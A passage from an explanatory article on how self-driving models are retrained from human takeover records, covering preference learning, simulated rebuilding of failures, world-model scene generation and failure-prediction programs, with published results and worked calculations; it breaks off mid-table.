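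As the model got better at driving, its average distance from the recorded expert paths rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, which counts as worse by the usual open-loop measure.

*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used takeovers by real people to train a driving model built on a language model that also processes images. A driver wearing a virtual-reality headset watched replays of scenes in which the model had crashed or got stuck, and took over when danger arose. Preference training then favoured the driver's action over the model's. In one scene, a pedestrian steps out of roadside bushes. The original model accelerated because the road appeared empty, whereas the driver slowed down before the pedestrian appeared because the bushes blocked the view. After training, the model also slowed down in a benchmark scene where a pedestrian runs out in front of a stopped car.

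Fang and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent, but they used Dev10, a small subset of Bench2Drive. If Dev10 has ten routes, as its name suggests, the model succeeded on three more routes than before, and the figures are not comparable with TakeAD's, which come from 220 routes.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get more training data from each takeover. Their simulator shows the human where the car will go over the next second if it continues as it is, and the human takes over if that looks bad. The researchers assume that the human's action would also be better than the model's in the next few predicted positions, so their training program adds those comparisons to the data. This lets the model learn about dangerous positions that the car never reached.

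The assumption becomes weaker the further ahead it extends, because the right steering now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues got the best results when they extended it four steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. With a real person supervising, the model reached a success rate of 76 per cent on new simulated roads after 10,000 training steps, of which the person drove 2,900. The best rival method reached 46 per cent. In a separate comparison, with a trained program replacing the person, the success rate was 4 per cent with the preference loss alone, 42 per cent with imitation alone and 81 per cent with both. Preference training alone did much better in TakeAD, probably because TakeAD's model could already drive, while this one started from nothing.

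### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues used real drivers on real roads, whose takeovers were sometimes late or wrong. Their method changes what the model copies only in the last six seconds before a takeover, and only where a trained scoring program rates another path clearly higher than the recorded one.

They begin by assembling alternatives. The simplest is the driver's own correction, started earlier. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the shifted path puts the car at

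p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

where Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. The first term looks ahead in the recording, and the second moves the result back so that the path starts where the car is. In an invented example, a car travels at 10 metres per second, and the driver takes over after two seconds and steers left. A shift of one second gives these positions:

| Seconds from now | Recorded path | Shifted path |
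|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m ahead, 0 m left | 10 m ahead, 0 m left |
| 2 | 20 m ahead, 0 m left | 20 m ahead, 0.5 m left |
| 3 | 30 m ahead, 0.5 m left | 30 m ahead, 1.5 m left |
| 4 | 40 m ahead, 1.5 m left | 40 m ahead, 2.5 m left |

If a street cleaner is standing 30 metres ahead, the shifted path passes a metre further to the left. The calculation moves the path without turning it, so it works best if the car has a similar speed and direction at both moments. Ren and colleagues discard a shifted path if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading differs by more than 30 degrees. They replace it with a random variation of the recorded path.

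Shifted corrections don't help when the takeover was unnecessary. The candidate list therefore also includes the deployed model's own 32 plans and three random variants of each, stretched or shrunk lengthwise and sideways. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, this makes 134 candidates.

The scoring program takes in the driving model's internal top-down picture of the scene and gives each candidate a score. It learns in two ways. In normal driving, and in human driving after a takeover, the right answer is whichever candidate lies closest to the path that the car really took. In the six seconds before a takeover this lesson counts for only a tenth as much, and a second loss applies:

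loss = log(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt))

Here s_rec is the score of the recorded path, and s_alt is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. The loss is about 2.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points above that average, and about 0.13 if it scores 2 points below. Training therefore lowers the score of the path that ended in a takeover relative to the alternatives as a group.

Ren and colleagues call this an unpaired preference loss because it never compares one particular path with another. TakeAD's loss treats the expert's action as good and the model's as bad. Both judgements are doubtful with real drivers, since the driver may have taken over late and nobody knows how the model's plan would have turned out. The unpaired loss assumes only that driving which ended in a takeover was probably not the best available. Even that is false when the takeover was needless, and the scoring program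 then has to rely on what it learned from normal driving.

The highest-scoring candidate path replaces the recorded path as the training target if a takeover follows within six seconds and the candidate scores more than 0.1 points higher. Otherwise, the recorded path remains the target. In a sample of training batches, this rule changed 34.39 per cent of the targets in the six-second windows. Ren and colleagues then retrained only the part of the driving model that proposes and selects paths. Only the developers run the scoring program, so the car needs no additional computing power.

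### What the retraining achieved

Of the 596 test scenes rebuilt from takeover records, 587 ran properly for every method. A run counted as a success if it passed automatic checks, mainly for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. The table shows the success rates in per cent, with the number of scenes, calculated from the published percentages, in brackets.

| Kind of scene | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Full method |
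|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in (245) | 86.94 | 84.90 | 92.65 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic (57) | 61.40 | 78.95 | 82.46 |
| Bypassing an obstacle, with oncoming traffic (49) | 40.82 | 38.78 | 51.02 |
| Junction (189) | 67.72 | 74.07 | 77.25 |
| Left turn across traffic, no separate signal (47) | 42.55 | 63.83 | 72.34 |
| All (587) | 70.87 | 75.30 | 81.60 |

The deployed model succeeded in 416 scenes, direct imitation of the recordings in 442, and the full method in 479. So copying even flawed takeovers without correction helped, but more than half of the total gain came from choosing better targets.

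The retrained car was weakest in the bypass scenes, where it still failed in 24 of 49. These scenes most resemble the street cleaner's case. Ren and colleagues don't explain why the car did poorly in them. It has to leave its lane and judge a gap in oncoming traffic, which is harder than braking, but left turns also require this to some extent, and the car improved much more on those. With so few scenes, a handful of odd ones could also account for a good part of the difference.

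Ren and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The success rate was 75.25 per cent with shifts of only 0.5 seconds and 75.93 per cent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds. It rose to 81.48 per cent only when they added shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds (these runs use 594 scenes, so the figure for the full method differs slightly). One reading is that many of the drivers' corrections came about two seconds too late. But without the random variants of the model's own plans, the rate fell to 73.23 per cent even with all five shifts, no better than direct imitation. With five variants per plan instead of three, it was 78.62 per cent. These uneven results suggest that the method needs careful tuning, and the published figures have no error margins.

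The choice of loss also affected the success rate. On the same 591 scenes, the full method reached 81.39 per cent, compared with 77.16 per cent when the scoring program was trained without any preference loss and 76.31 per cent when it was trained with paired preferences, which treat the recorded path as the good one. When Ren and colleagues removed the six-second limit and the 0.1-point margin, the program replaced 77.87 per cent of the targets and the success rate fell to 79.36 per cent, which suggests that most of the recorded driving was fine to copy.

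### What the test leaves open

All the test scenes come from one fleet's records of takeovers in the same kind of car, and they fall into five familiar categories. The test results are good evidence that the model can recognise a situation similar to one it has seen and act on it. They provide almost no evidence about how it handles scenes without precedent, because every test scene had already happened to the fleet, and most had happened many times in similar form.

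The surrounding traffic replays the recording and doesn't react to the car, which can make the results look worse or better than they should. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, it may get hit by a replayed vehicle whose real driver would have slowed down. It may also get through a gap only because the replayed traffic happened to leave one. The main checks concern collisions, so an overly cautious car that stops and waits could score well. The pedestrian example shows that the retrained model can drive on afterwards, but the success rates don't show how often it does.

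Freezing most of the model also limits what it can learn. If the frozen part represents a fallen mannequin the same way as a shadow on the road, retraining the path planner will not enable the model to distinguish them. Ren and colleagues plan to extend the training to the whole model. They have not reported how the retrained version performs on real roads.

### Keeping the old skills

Teaching a network something new can damage its existing skills, because both depend on the same internal numbers. *Improvements to dark experience replay and reservoir sampling* (2026) describes this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, as a major issue for continual learning, which tries to add skills to a model over time. It is a particular risk when training on takeovers, because they are few and unusual compared with the driving the model learned first.

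Older, hand-written systems have a similar problem. According to Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, a rule that engineers add to fix one disengagement may contradict other driving functions. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* points out that more training doesn't always help a learned driver either, and proposes a method that aims to guarantee that further training never makes the car drive worse.

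Ren and colleagues' results may show some forgetting. Direct imitation raised the overall success rate, but successes fell from 213 scenes to 208 when other vehicles cut in, and from 20 to 19 in bypass scenes. A drop of six scenes could be chance, but three of the other methods they compared also did worse than the deployed model on cut-ins. One of them, which adjusts the recorded paths by fixed mathematical criteria, succeeded in 13 fewer. The full method improved in all five categories.

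Even that doesn't rule out forgetting. The full method gained a net 63 scenes over the deployed model, which could mean 63 repaired and none broken, or 90 repaired and 27 broken. The closed-loop test also contains only difficult scenes. Ren and colleagues tested the scoring program on ordinary expert driving, but not the retrained car, so it is unknown whether the car still follows an empty road as smoothly as before.

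Developers have several ways to protect old skills. TakeAD mixes the original demonstrations back in at every imitation stage, a technique called replay. Fang and colleagues describe an optional penalty that grows as the retrained model's choices move away from the original's. Ren and colleagues freeze most of the network and leave the targets for normal driving unchanged. Each precaution also limits how much the model can learn from a takeover, so developers may have to loosen them to change its behaviour in a very strange scene.

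Buses are well suited to this kind of training because they drive the same routes every day. *DTCCL* (2025) presents a system in which a remote computer responds to each disengagement by moving the surrounding road users to generate good and bad variants of the scene. The planner then learns to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. On urban bus routes, this improved overall planning performance by 48.6 per cent compared with direct retraining.

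How much a model forgets may depend on how similar the new training data is to the old. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, developed a theory that uses measures of similarity between tasks to predict how well a network learns them in sequence. They found that performance can change abruptly at certain levels of similarity. They worked with standard benchmark tasks, not driving, but if driving models behave the same way, a batch of takeovers only slightly less similar to the earlier data could cause much more forgetting.

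In a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles*, Haohan Yang and colleagues combined continual learning with human guidance. Ren and colleagues, whose paper shares a co-author with Yang's, cite it to support using takeover records as feedback from a deployed model's own driving. A fleet that learns this way will be retrained many times, and each round can undo some of the improvement from an earlier one. To detect this, developers would have to keep the test scenes from every previous round and rerun them all before each update.

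## Rebuilding and varying a failure in simulation

A takeover record contains one street cleaner walking at one speed and one driver's response. A model trained on it can learn what that driver did but can't try other responses. In a simulator, developers can rebuild the scene and let the model attempt it thousands of times, varying whether, when and how fast the cleaner steps out. They then test the retrained model on the original scene and on others.

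The model usually practises by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The simulator awards points for progress and deducts them for collisions, and the training software makes high-scoring choices more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right answer, and the model can crash repeatedly as it learns.

### When to let the cyclist react

The simplest rebuilt scene is a replay, in which the other road users don't react to the car. Suppose a cyclist rode across the car's path and the driver took over. In a replay, the cyclist reaches the same spot at the same instant every time, so a model can pass the test by learning to brake two seconds into the scene, without responding to the cyclist at all. Developers can instead use simulated road users that react to the car, but then the cyclist may wait at the kerb, and the model doesn't get to practise the situation that led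 to the takeover.

Cao and colleagues combined the two for takeovers that may have happened only once. In their "imagination environment", the other road users follow the recording up to a switch point and react to the car after that. If the switch comes too early, whatever caused the takeover may not happen again, and if it comes too late, the model memorises the recording. With a well-chosen switch point, the system learned to handle the original takeover and similar ones.

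To choose that point, developers have to know what went wrong and when. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which continues the same project, automates this step.

### Finding the unusual road user

Zhou and colleagues look for a road user who did something rare in their driving model's training data. The model uses the positions and speeds of nearby road users, not camera images, so the search covers only movement.

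A second network, trained on the driving model's past experience, predicts where each road user might be one second later. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or walk, so the network produces a range of possible positions. The program draws 1,000 of them, fits a smooth probability distribution to them, and compares it with where the pedestrian went. If that position had a probability below 0.01 per cent, the program treats the behaviour as out of distribution.

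The program checks every road user in the recording for improbable positions. If it finds one, it treats that road user's movement from the first improbable position until the takeover as the cause. In one case, the network predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up. In another, among several parked and moving vehicles, the program picked out the one that cut in. If no road user moved improbably, the program classes the takeover as casual, meaning that the driver had no particular reason to intervene, and discards it.

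Each practice run in the imagination environment then uses one of two versions of the scene, chosen at random. In the first, the cyclist follows the recording through the dangerous move and reacts to the car only afterwards, so the danger always occurs. In the second, the cyclist starts reacting just as the move would begin, and will probably behave normally. Without the second version, the car might learn to stop for every cyclist.

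### Training on five cases in a hundred

Zhou and colleagues started from 2,843 disengagements of test cars in Beijing and Guangzhou. They used the CARLA simulator to rebuild 100 cases of a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road, and 100 of a vehicle overtaking the car on a narrow street and cutting back in. They trained on about five cases of each kind and tested on all 200. They also added milder scenes, in which the pedestrian speeds up only slightly or the other vehicle moves a little within its lane, to see whether the car had become too cautious.

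The table gives the results in per cent. "Stuck" is the share of cases that the car neither passed nor ended in a collision.

| Training | Crossing: collided | Crossing: stuck | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: stuck | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 45 | 0 | 55 | 42 | 0 | 58 |
| Random starting point for the cause | 12 | 39 | 49 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| DRARL | 0 | 18 | 82 | 6 | 13 | 81 |

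The car that practised on replays collided in almost half the cases, even though these closely resembled the scenes it had trained on. Choosing the starting point at random made the car overly cautious but still unreliable. Zhou and colleagues also tried fixed starting points. Starting at the moment of takeover brought almost no improvement, presumably because the car was already in trouble by then. Starting earlier helped only up to a point.

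The conclusion that DRARL prevents excessive caution is a little generous, since the car still got stuck in 18 per cent of the crossing cases. The results are good evidence that a model can learn a type of failure from a handful of examples, but they don't cover unrelated scenes or real roads.

### Failures without an unusual road user

To test the filter for casual takeovers, Zhou and colleagues took 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each as a takeover without a reason. The program correctly found no cause in 92.5 per cent of them, and in 99.7 per cent when it ignored road users more than 20 metres away. It therefore rarely finds a cause where there is none, but the test did not measure how often it discards a takeover that did have one.

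It will tend to do so whenever the car fails among people who are behaving normally. A street cleaner crossing at a steady walk could be such a case. In a clearer case from the bus project *DTCCL*, the bus detected a red light but planned to drive through it anyway. DRARL would probably class that takeover as casual, because no other road user did anything odd.

*DTCCL* instead filtered takeovers by replaying each one in simulation with the original planner in control, and kept the 756 cases in which the planner consistently failed. This can catch the red light, but only if the simulator reproduces the failure.

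To make safe variants of these cases, they removed road users who didn't affect the bus, for instance, and to make unsafe ones they inserted a braking vehicle in front of it. On more than 2,500 past takeovers, the planner scored 51.5 after direct retraining and 51.2 with safe variants added, so the safe variants alone didn't help. The full method, which also uses unsafe variants, raised the score to 69.7. That is 35 per cent better than direct retraining, less than the 48.6 per cent improvement given in the paper's summary. Most of the gain came from larger safety margins and better progress along the route. The collision score, on which 100 is best, rose only from 94.5 to 96.5.

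### A warning before the takeover

The driving model in Gao and colleagues' system, TakeVLA, writes itself a short instruction with a reason before it plans a path, and the path depends on that text. This lets developers use the moments before a takeover, when nobody has yet demonstrated better driving. Gao and colleagues do so by moving a warning earlier, rather than the driver's swerve as Ren and colleagues did.

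The researchers used CARLA and the same rule-based expert as in TakeAD. The expert took over for two and a half seconds if the model failed to slow down behind another vehicle, if a collision was less than a second away, or if the car got stuck in dense traffic. For the second before each takeover, the training data contain the text the model should have written, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision, but no path to copy. The model has already learned to match its driving to its words, so an earlier warning should lead to earlier braking. They measured this by time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed. The average rose from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds when they added these warnings.

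The reinforcement learning stage, called "Scenario Dreaming", rebuilds two seconds of a takeover scene as boxes moving on a flat plane. The model tries eight responses to the scene, and each loses points for straying from the expert's path and many more for hitting someone. Training then favours the responses that score above the average of the eight. The other road users only repeat their recorded movements, so despite the stage's name, the model never meets a different version of the scene.

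That may be why the stage added little. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the success rate rose from 64.84 to 68.52 per cent after one round of training on the takeovers alone. Scenario Dreaming raised it from 68.35 to 68.81 per cent, or about one route. Time to collision improved slightly more, growing by another 0.17 seconds.

After three rounds of the full method, the success rate reached 73.73 per cent. Success at merging rose from 51.9 to 63.6 per cent, and at overtaking from 53.3 to 64.4 per cent, while giving way to other traffic stayed at 50 per cent. Success on routes that test traffic signs and signals rose from 78.4 to 85.5 per cent, although no takeover condition involved signs or signals. The model may have learned something that also helps on those routes, or fewer of them may have ended in a collision, since any violation, including a collision, counts as a failure.

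### Searching ordinary logs for failures

Developers can find failures without waiting for a takeover. In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a trained driving model on ordinary recordings, simulated its plan in a simple simulation with the recorded traffic, and kept the scenes where the car hit something or left the road. In about half the training scenes from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, they found 5,340 such cases, roughly one scene in ten. They call these long-tail events, but at that frequency many must have been fairly ordinary scenes that this model handled badly.

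They then rebuild each scene using 3D Gaussian splatting, so that the simulator can generate camera images for the model. This method represents the street as a very large number of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. Each moving road user has its own set of blobs, so the simulator can move or remove a van. It can also show the street from places the recording car never went, which is necessary as soon as the model steers differently from that car.

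A world model, a learned program that predicts how a scene will continue, generates new movements for the other vehicles. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step until plausible movements emerge, so different noise produces different behaviour. Li and colleagues steer this process in two ways. One keeps the original encounter but moves each nearby road user's destination by up to a metre. The other, which they call an intent attack, gives one of the road users nearest the car a destination within a metre or two of the car's own, so the two are likely to get in each other's way.

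The driving model trains in these scenes with a reward that gives progress along the route and time to collision a weight of 5 each, and comfort a weight of 2. A car that makes 60 per cent of the possible progress and keeps a safe distance but brakes uncomfortably earns (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 12, or about 0.67. If it hits a parked car through its own fault, the reward halves to 0.33. If it hits a moving road user or leaves the road, the reward is zero. A penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour and a share of ordinary recordings in the training data protect the model's old skills.

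### Practice compared with more recordings

Li and colleagues tested on 288 difficult scenes from a part of nuPlan that they had not used for training. A run succeeded if the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. All three measures in the table run from 0 to 100, and the overall score combines safety and progress.

| Extra training | Success | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
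| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of ordinary scenes | 69.6 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of failure scenes | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of failure scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Practice in rebuilt scenes, without the world model | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Practice with the world model's traffic | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Practice improved the success rate, but recordings of failures did not. New traffic raised the rate by a further 11 points but lowered progress by 9 points, so part of the gain comes from more cautious driving. The synthetic replays achieved nearly the same success rate with a car that made far less progress, so the success rate can be misleading by itself.

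The extra practice also beat training on twice as many recordings. Li and colleagues estimate that matching it would take about ten times as many, but they extrapolated that figure from a curve and did not train such a model.

They used only one round of practice because further rounds tended to make their fairly small model unstable. Gao and colleagues' larger model improved in each of three rounds, so model size may matter, though the two methods differ in many other ways.

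### From simulation to Shanghai

Li and colleagues also applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which runs in more than a million vehicles. The original model had learned from over 80,000 hours of driving. For the extra training, they mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones.

Huawei's simulation tests help separate gains on the targeted failures from gains elsewhere. In rare cut-in scenes, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5 per cent. In other rare scenes, collisions at junctions fell by 24.1 per cent, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8 per cent. Across 10,986 common scenes, collisions with moving road users fell by 13.2 per cent and with stationary objects by 20 per cent.

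So the benefit extended beyond rare scenes, but it was largest for cut-ins, which the intent attack is designed to produce. It was much smaller for pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour Li and colleagues say the world model reproduces less well. Cut-ins may also be easier to fix. The common scenes are ordinary traffic, so they don't show how the car would cope with a parade.

The researchers then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai, twice by day on fast urban roads and once by night on smaller streets. The retrained model needed no interventions. The original model needed one, when it tried to accelerate as another car began to merge into its lane. The other driver had to abandon the lane change.

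This is the only real road test reported for any of the methods above, but a difference of one intervention is very weak evidence. If the original model needs help once every 200 kilometres on average, an identical model would still complete a 200-kilometre test without help about 37 per cent of the time. The simulated results rest on far more cases, but they don't give collision rates for the road because the generated tests contain far more danger than normal traffic. Testers would have to weight the scenes to correct for that.

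The retrained model's success in a similar cut-in is better described as recognising a known kind of failure than as out-of-distribution generalisation. The particular car and gap were new, but the model had been trained specifically for cut-ins. Li and colleagues call the cut-in a genuine test of such generalisation because that exact encounter could not have been in the training data, but the same is true of nearly every moment on a public road.

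### What the generator leaves out

Variation stops a model from memorising one encounter, but developers or their software still decide what can vary. World Engine pushes overlapping vehicles apart, pulls stray ones back towards a lane, and rejects any scene in which a vehicle leaves the legal roadway. These rules remove many unrealistic scenes, but they also exclude plausible ones, such as a lorry mounting the pavement or a driver fleeing across a verge. Similarly, moving a street cleaner's destination by a metre produces more scenes with street cleaners, but none with a different hazard, such as a fallen mannequin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't discover a type of danger missing from the logs.

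Waymo hopes to get around this with a generator trained on much more than its cars have recorded. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator developed from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and its users, or describe a scene in words, and the simulator produces camera images and matching lidar data. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, and a tumbleweed the size of a car. The simulator can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded, so the fleet can practice on scenes that other people filmed.

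This is probably the most promising way to prepare for scenes a fleet has never met. Someone still has to think of the elephant or find the video, and the generator has to get the animal's behaviour right as well as its appearance. If a simulated elephant always walks off the road, the car will learn to wait for it. Waymo's account includes no figures on whether practice in these scenes improves driving on real roads.

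Generators can also be unreliable at drawing objects that are rare in their training data. In the data behind *M4World* (2026), another driving world model, many rare objects appear in fewer than five clips, and general training did not make the model draw them reliably on request. Its developers had to train it further for each rare object, using equal shares of clips with the object and ordinary clips. They warn that retraining the whole model on so few clips can make its output less varied.

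*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that recorded driving data also contains few crashes, because the people who record it usually resolve a conflict before it becomes one. A world model that learns from such data has seen many near misses end well, and may therefore show a car avoiding a crash even when it brakes too late. To correct this, the researchers added videos of real accidents to the training data. They then used the model to help choose actions from real sensor data, which a research van had collected in staged pedestrian crossings. This tests the method on real images, though with pedestrians who were following a script.

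Even when the simulated events are realistic, the images can be wrong. Splatting works well near the recorded route, but the images degrade as the simulated car moves away from it, as it does when it tries a new way out of trouble. A driving model could learn to respond to these visual flaws. Waymo says its generated scenes hold up better on new routes, but a generator can also fill in what no camera recorded incorrectly, and a convincing image makes the error harder to spot.

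Simulated drivers cause a similar problem. If they always brake when the car pushes into a gap, reinforcement learning will reward pushing in, and the car may do the same on real roads, where some drivers don't brake. If the simulated drivers are too aggressive, the car may learn to wait for larger gaps than real traffic offers.

A developer can also simulate the right kind of scene and still have cars that handle it badly. Waymo's February 2026 post showed a simulated flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road in Texas. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that the company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. According to the recall documents, the cars might detect a flooded lane on faster roads and "slow but not stop". Waymo's post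 doesn't say whether its cars had practised in the flooded cul-de-sac. Even if they had, a car that learned to drive slowly through shallow water on a quiet street could still make the wrong choice at 40 miles per hour.

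## Predicting a takeover from patterns seen before earlier ones

Even a well-retrained driving model will sometimes fail, so developers can also use takeover records to train a separate warning program that estimates how likely a takeover is in the next few seconds. The program only has to detect that the last few seconds resemble those before earlier takeovers.

Robotics researchers call this approach introspection. The name is slightly misleading, because the second program often monitors the first from outside, without access to its inner workings. The second program learns from recordings of the first succeeding and failing, then classifies new moments as likely successes or failures. This can be easier than driving well. A passenger who has never driven can still learn that a particular driver gets into trouble on narrow roads in the rain.

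### From a drone to a car

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, worked with a small drone that flew through dense forest using a single forward-facing camera. Its vision software estimated the distance to the trees, and a planner chose a path between them. To find out when the software was wrong, they recorded the forest with a more reliable stereo camera as well. For each image, they measured how many of the possible paths the software had correctly classed as clear or blocked. They then trained a separate neural network to predict that score from the images alone.

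If the predicted chance of failure rose above 0.5, the drone dropped its plan and shifted position for about three seconds to get a better view. With this precaution it flew about a kilometre on average before a pilot had to intervene. The network raised alarms at overexposed images, at fast turns, and at open ground, which it had not seen before. The open-ground case suggests that introspection can sometimes catch unfamiliar scenes, but it is only one example.

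Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to cars. They trained a driving model on video from Swiss roads and counted a failure whenever its steering or speed differed too much from the human driver's. A second network predicted whether this would happen within the next two seconds. They divided about 150,000 recorded sequences into three equal parts, trained the driving model on the first and the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. They used different recordings to train the two networks because a driving model makes unusually few mistakes on recordings it was trained on, so a predictor trained on the same ones would underestimate how often the model fails.

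In the test, a human took over for the tenth of the driving that the predictor rated riskiest. When a failure was defined as an error of at least 10 degrees in steering-wheel angle or 5 kilometres per hour in speed, this improved safety by 52.5 per cent compared with handing over at regular intervals for the same total time. With limits of 5 degrees and 2 kilometres per hour, the gain was only 6.9 per cent, perhaps because small differences in human driving are mostly noise. Safety here means agreement with the human driver, which is a weak substitute for actual safety. Many failures occurred at junctions, where the driving model had no information about which road the driver intended to take.

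Disagreement between two steering systems can also serve as a warning. In *Arguing Machines* (2017), Fridman and colleagues fitted a Tesla with a second network that worked out its own steering commands, and a display alerted the driver when these differed from Autopilot's. The second network needs examples of good driving but no recorded failures. Kuhn (2022) reports in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* that this method predicted Autopilot's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90 per cent accuracy.

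Kuhn rebuilt the method for BMW's test cars, where it reached only 56.6 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. A related method, which like HG-DAgger measures disagreement within an ensemble, reached 63.1 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the roads, because Fridman and colleagues recorded their disengagements on highways, where the lane largely determines the steering. In a town, two good systems may steer differently. Kuhn also had much less data to train the steering network. Still, the result suggests that disagreement is a poor guide to failure in some settings, and that learning from the failures themselves is worthwhile.

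### Ten seconds before each takeover

Kuhn's dissertation describes the warning program that Steinbach's group built with BMW. For six months, BMW development cars with safety drivers at the wheel drove around Munich in a prototype automated mode, in snow, rain, fog and sunshine. The cars recorded 2,549 disengagements. Either the car's own safety checks or the driver started each one, and Kuhn treated both kinds as failures. The training data consisted of the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of random ten-second stretches of uninterrupted driving, about 14 hours in all.

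A program cut each stretch into overlapping three-second samples, each starting a tenth of a second after the last. Every sample from a stretch that ended in a disengagement was labelled "failure", including the first, which ended seven seconds before the event. This labelling makes an early warning possible. It also means the classifiers learned the conditions that surround a takeover, which may be present well before the system makes any mistake.

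The first classifier used only the car's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn. A recurrent network processed these measurements in order, retaining information from earlier ones. On average, the cars began to brake about six seconds before a disengagement, and their movements became more erratic in the last few seconds. Three-second samples worked better than shorter or longer ones.

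The second classifier used the front camera. To save computing time, Kuhn combined three seconds of video into one picture. The program takes four grey images, one second apart, subtracts each from the next, and stores the three differences as the red, green and blue parts of a single colour image. This removes anything unchanged, so whatever has moved or appeared stands out. A convolutional network, which passes small filters across the picture to find edges and then larger shapes, classifies the result. The network was already trained on more than a million ordinary photographs, so Kuhn had to retrain only its last layers. This helped because 2,549 failures are few for image recognition.

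The third classifier used the system's plans. Ten times a second, the system planned the car's path for the next three seconds. When the system has trouble, it may keep changing this plan before the car's movement changes. In one record, it repeatedly planned a lane change to the left, with a sharper turn each time. It finally planned to stop, and the safety driver took over. A second recurrent network learned to detect such patterns. Some of the original records lacked the planned paths, so Kuhn added another month of driving, which brought the data set to 2,624 disengagements and 2,624 uninterrupted stretches.

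Each classifier produces a failure probability ten times a second. The program averages these over the last three seconds so that a bump in the road doesn't set off an alarm. It then takes the plain average of the three classifiers' results. If the state classifier gives 0.4, the path classifier 0.5 and the image classifier 0.9, the combined probability is 0.6, and anything above 0.5 counts as a predicted failure. Kuhn tried giving the better classifiers more weight, but this did not help.

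The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all predictions in a stretch. The AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8 | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6 | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1 | 0.915 |
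| State and paths | 81.1 | 0.883 |
| State and images | 88.2 | 0.953 |
| Images and paths | 88.8 | 0.956 |
| All three | 89.1 | 0.956 |

The images provided most of the information. Adding either the planned paths or the state data improved the predictions considerably, but adding both was hardly better than adding one. The planned paths were more useful than the state data early on, and the state data became slightly more useful in the last three seconds, once the trouble showed in the car's movements. Seven seconds before a disengagement, the combined program caught over 86 per cent of failures, with a false positive rate below 15 per cent.

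At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers just under 100 metres in seven seconds. That is plenty of time for a driver who is already watching the road, but it may be too little for one who isn't, since Kuhn cites research in which people needed up to half a minute to regain control.

The figures in the group's earlier papers differ, mainly because those papers used other inputs and less data. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used three months of records, with state data and the number of objects the car had detected as inputs. They reported an accuracy of more than 80 per cent up to seven seconds ahead. The follow-up journal paper, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*, reported more than 85 per cent seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate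 of 20 per cent. It did not use planned paths, which the group introduced in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*.

At the seven-second mark, the dissertation's result is very close to the journal paper's. The dissertation's best figure, 89.1 per cent, is clearly higher, but it includes the final seconds, when prediction is easier. If "accuracy" has its usual meaning, the journal version must have caught about 90 per cent of failures, slightly more than the dissertation's later program, and raised more false alarms.

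### From a balanced test to the road

Half of the stretches of driving in these tests ended in a disengagement. If the program raises an alarm for 86 per cent of those and 15 per cent of the others, about 85 per cent of its alarms are correct. Takeovers are much rarer on the road, so most alarms there will be false.

Suppose that a car needs one takeover an hour, and that the program makes one independent decision for every ten seconds of driving. An hour contains 360 such windows, of which one ends in a takeover and 359 do not. The program flags the one with a probability of 0.86, and it also flags 15 per cent of the 359, or about 54. The share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is therefore

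0.86 / (0.86 + 0.15 × 359) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 per cent. A better driving system makes the figure worse, as the table shows.

| | One takeover an hour | One takeover per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
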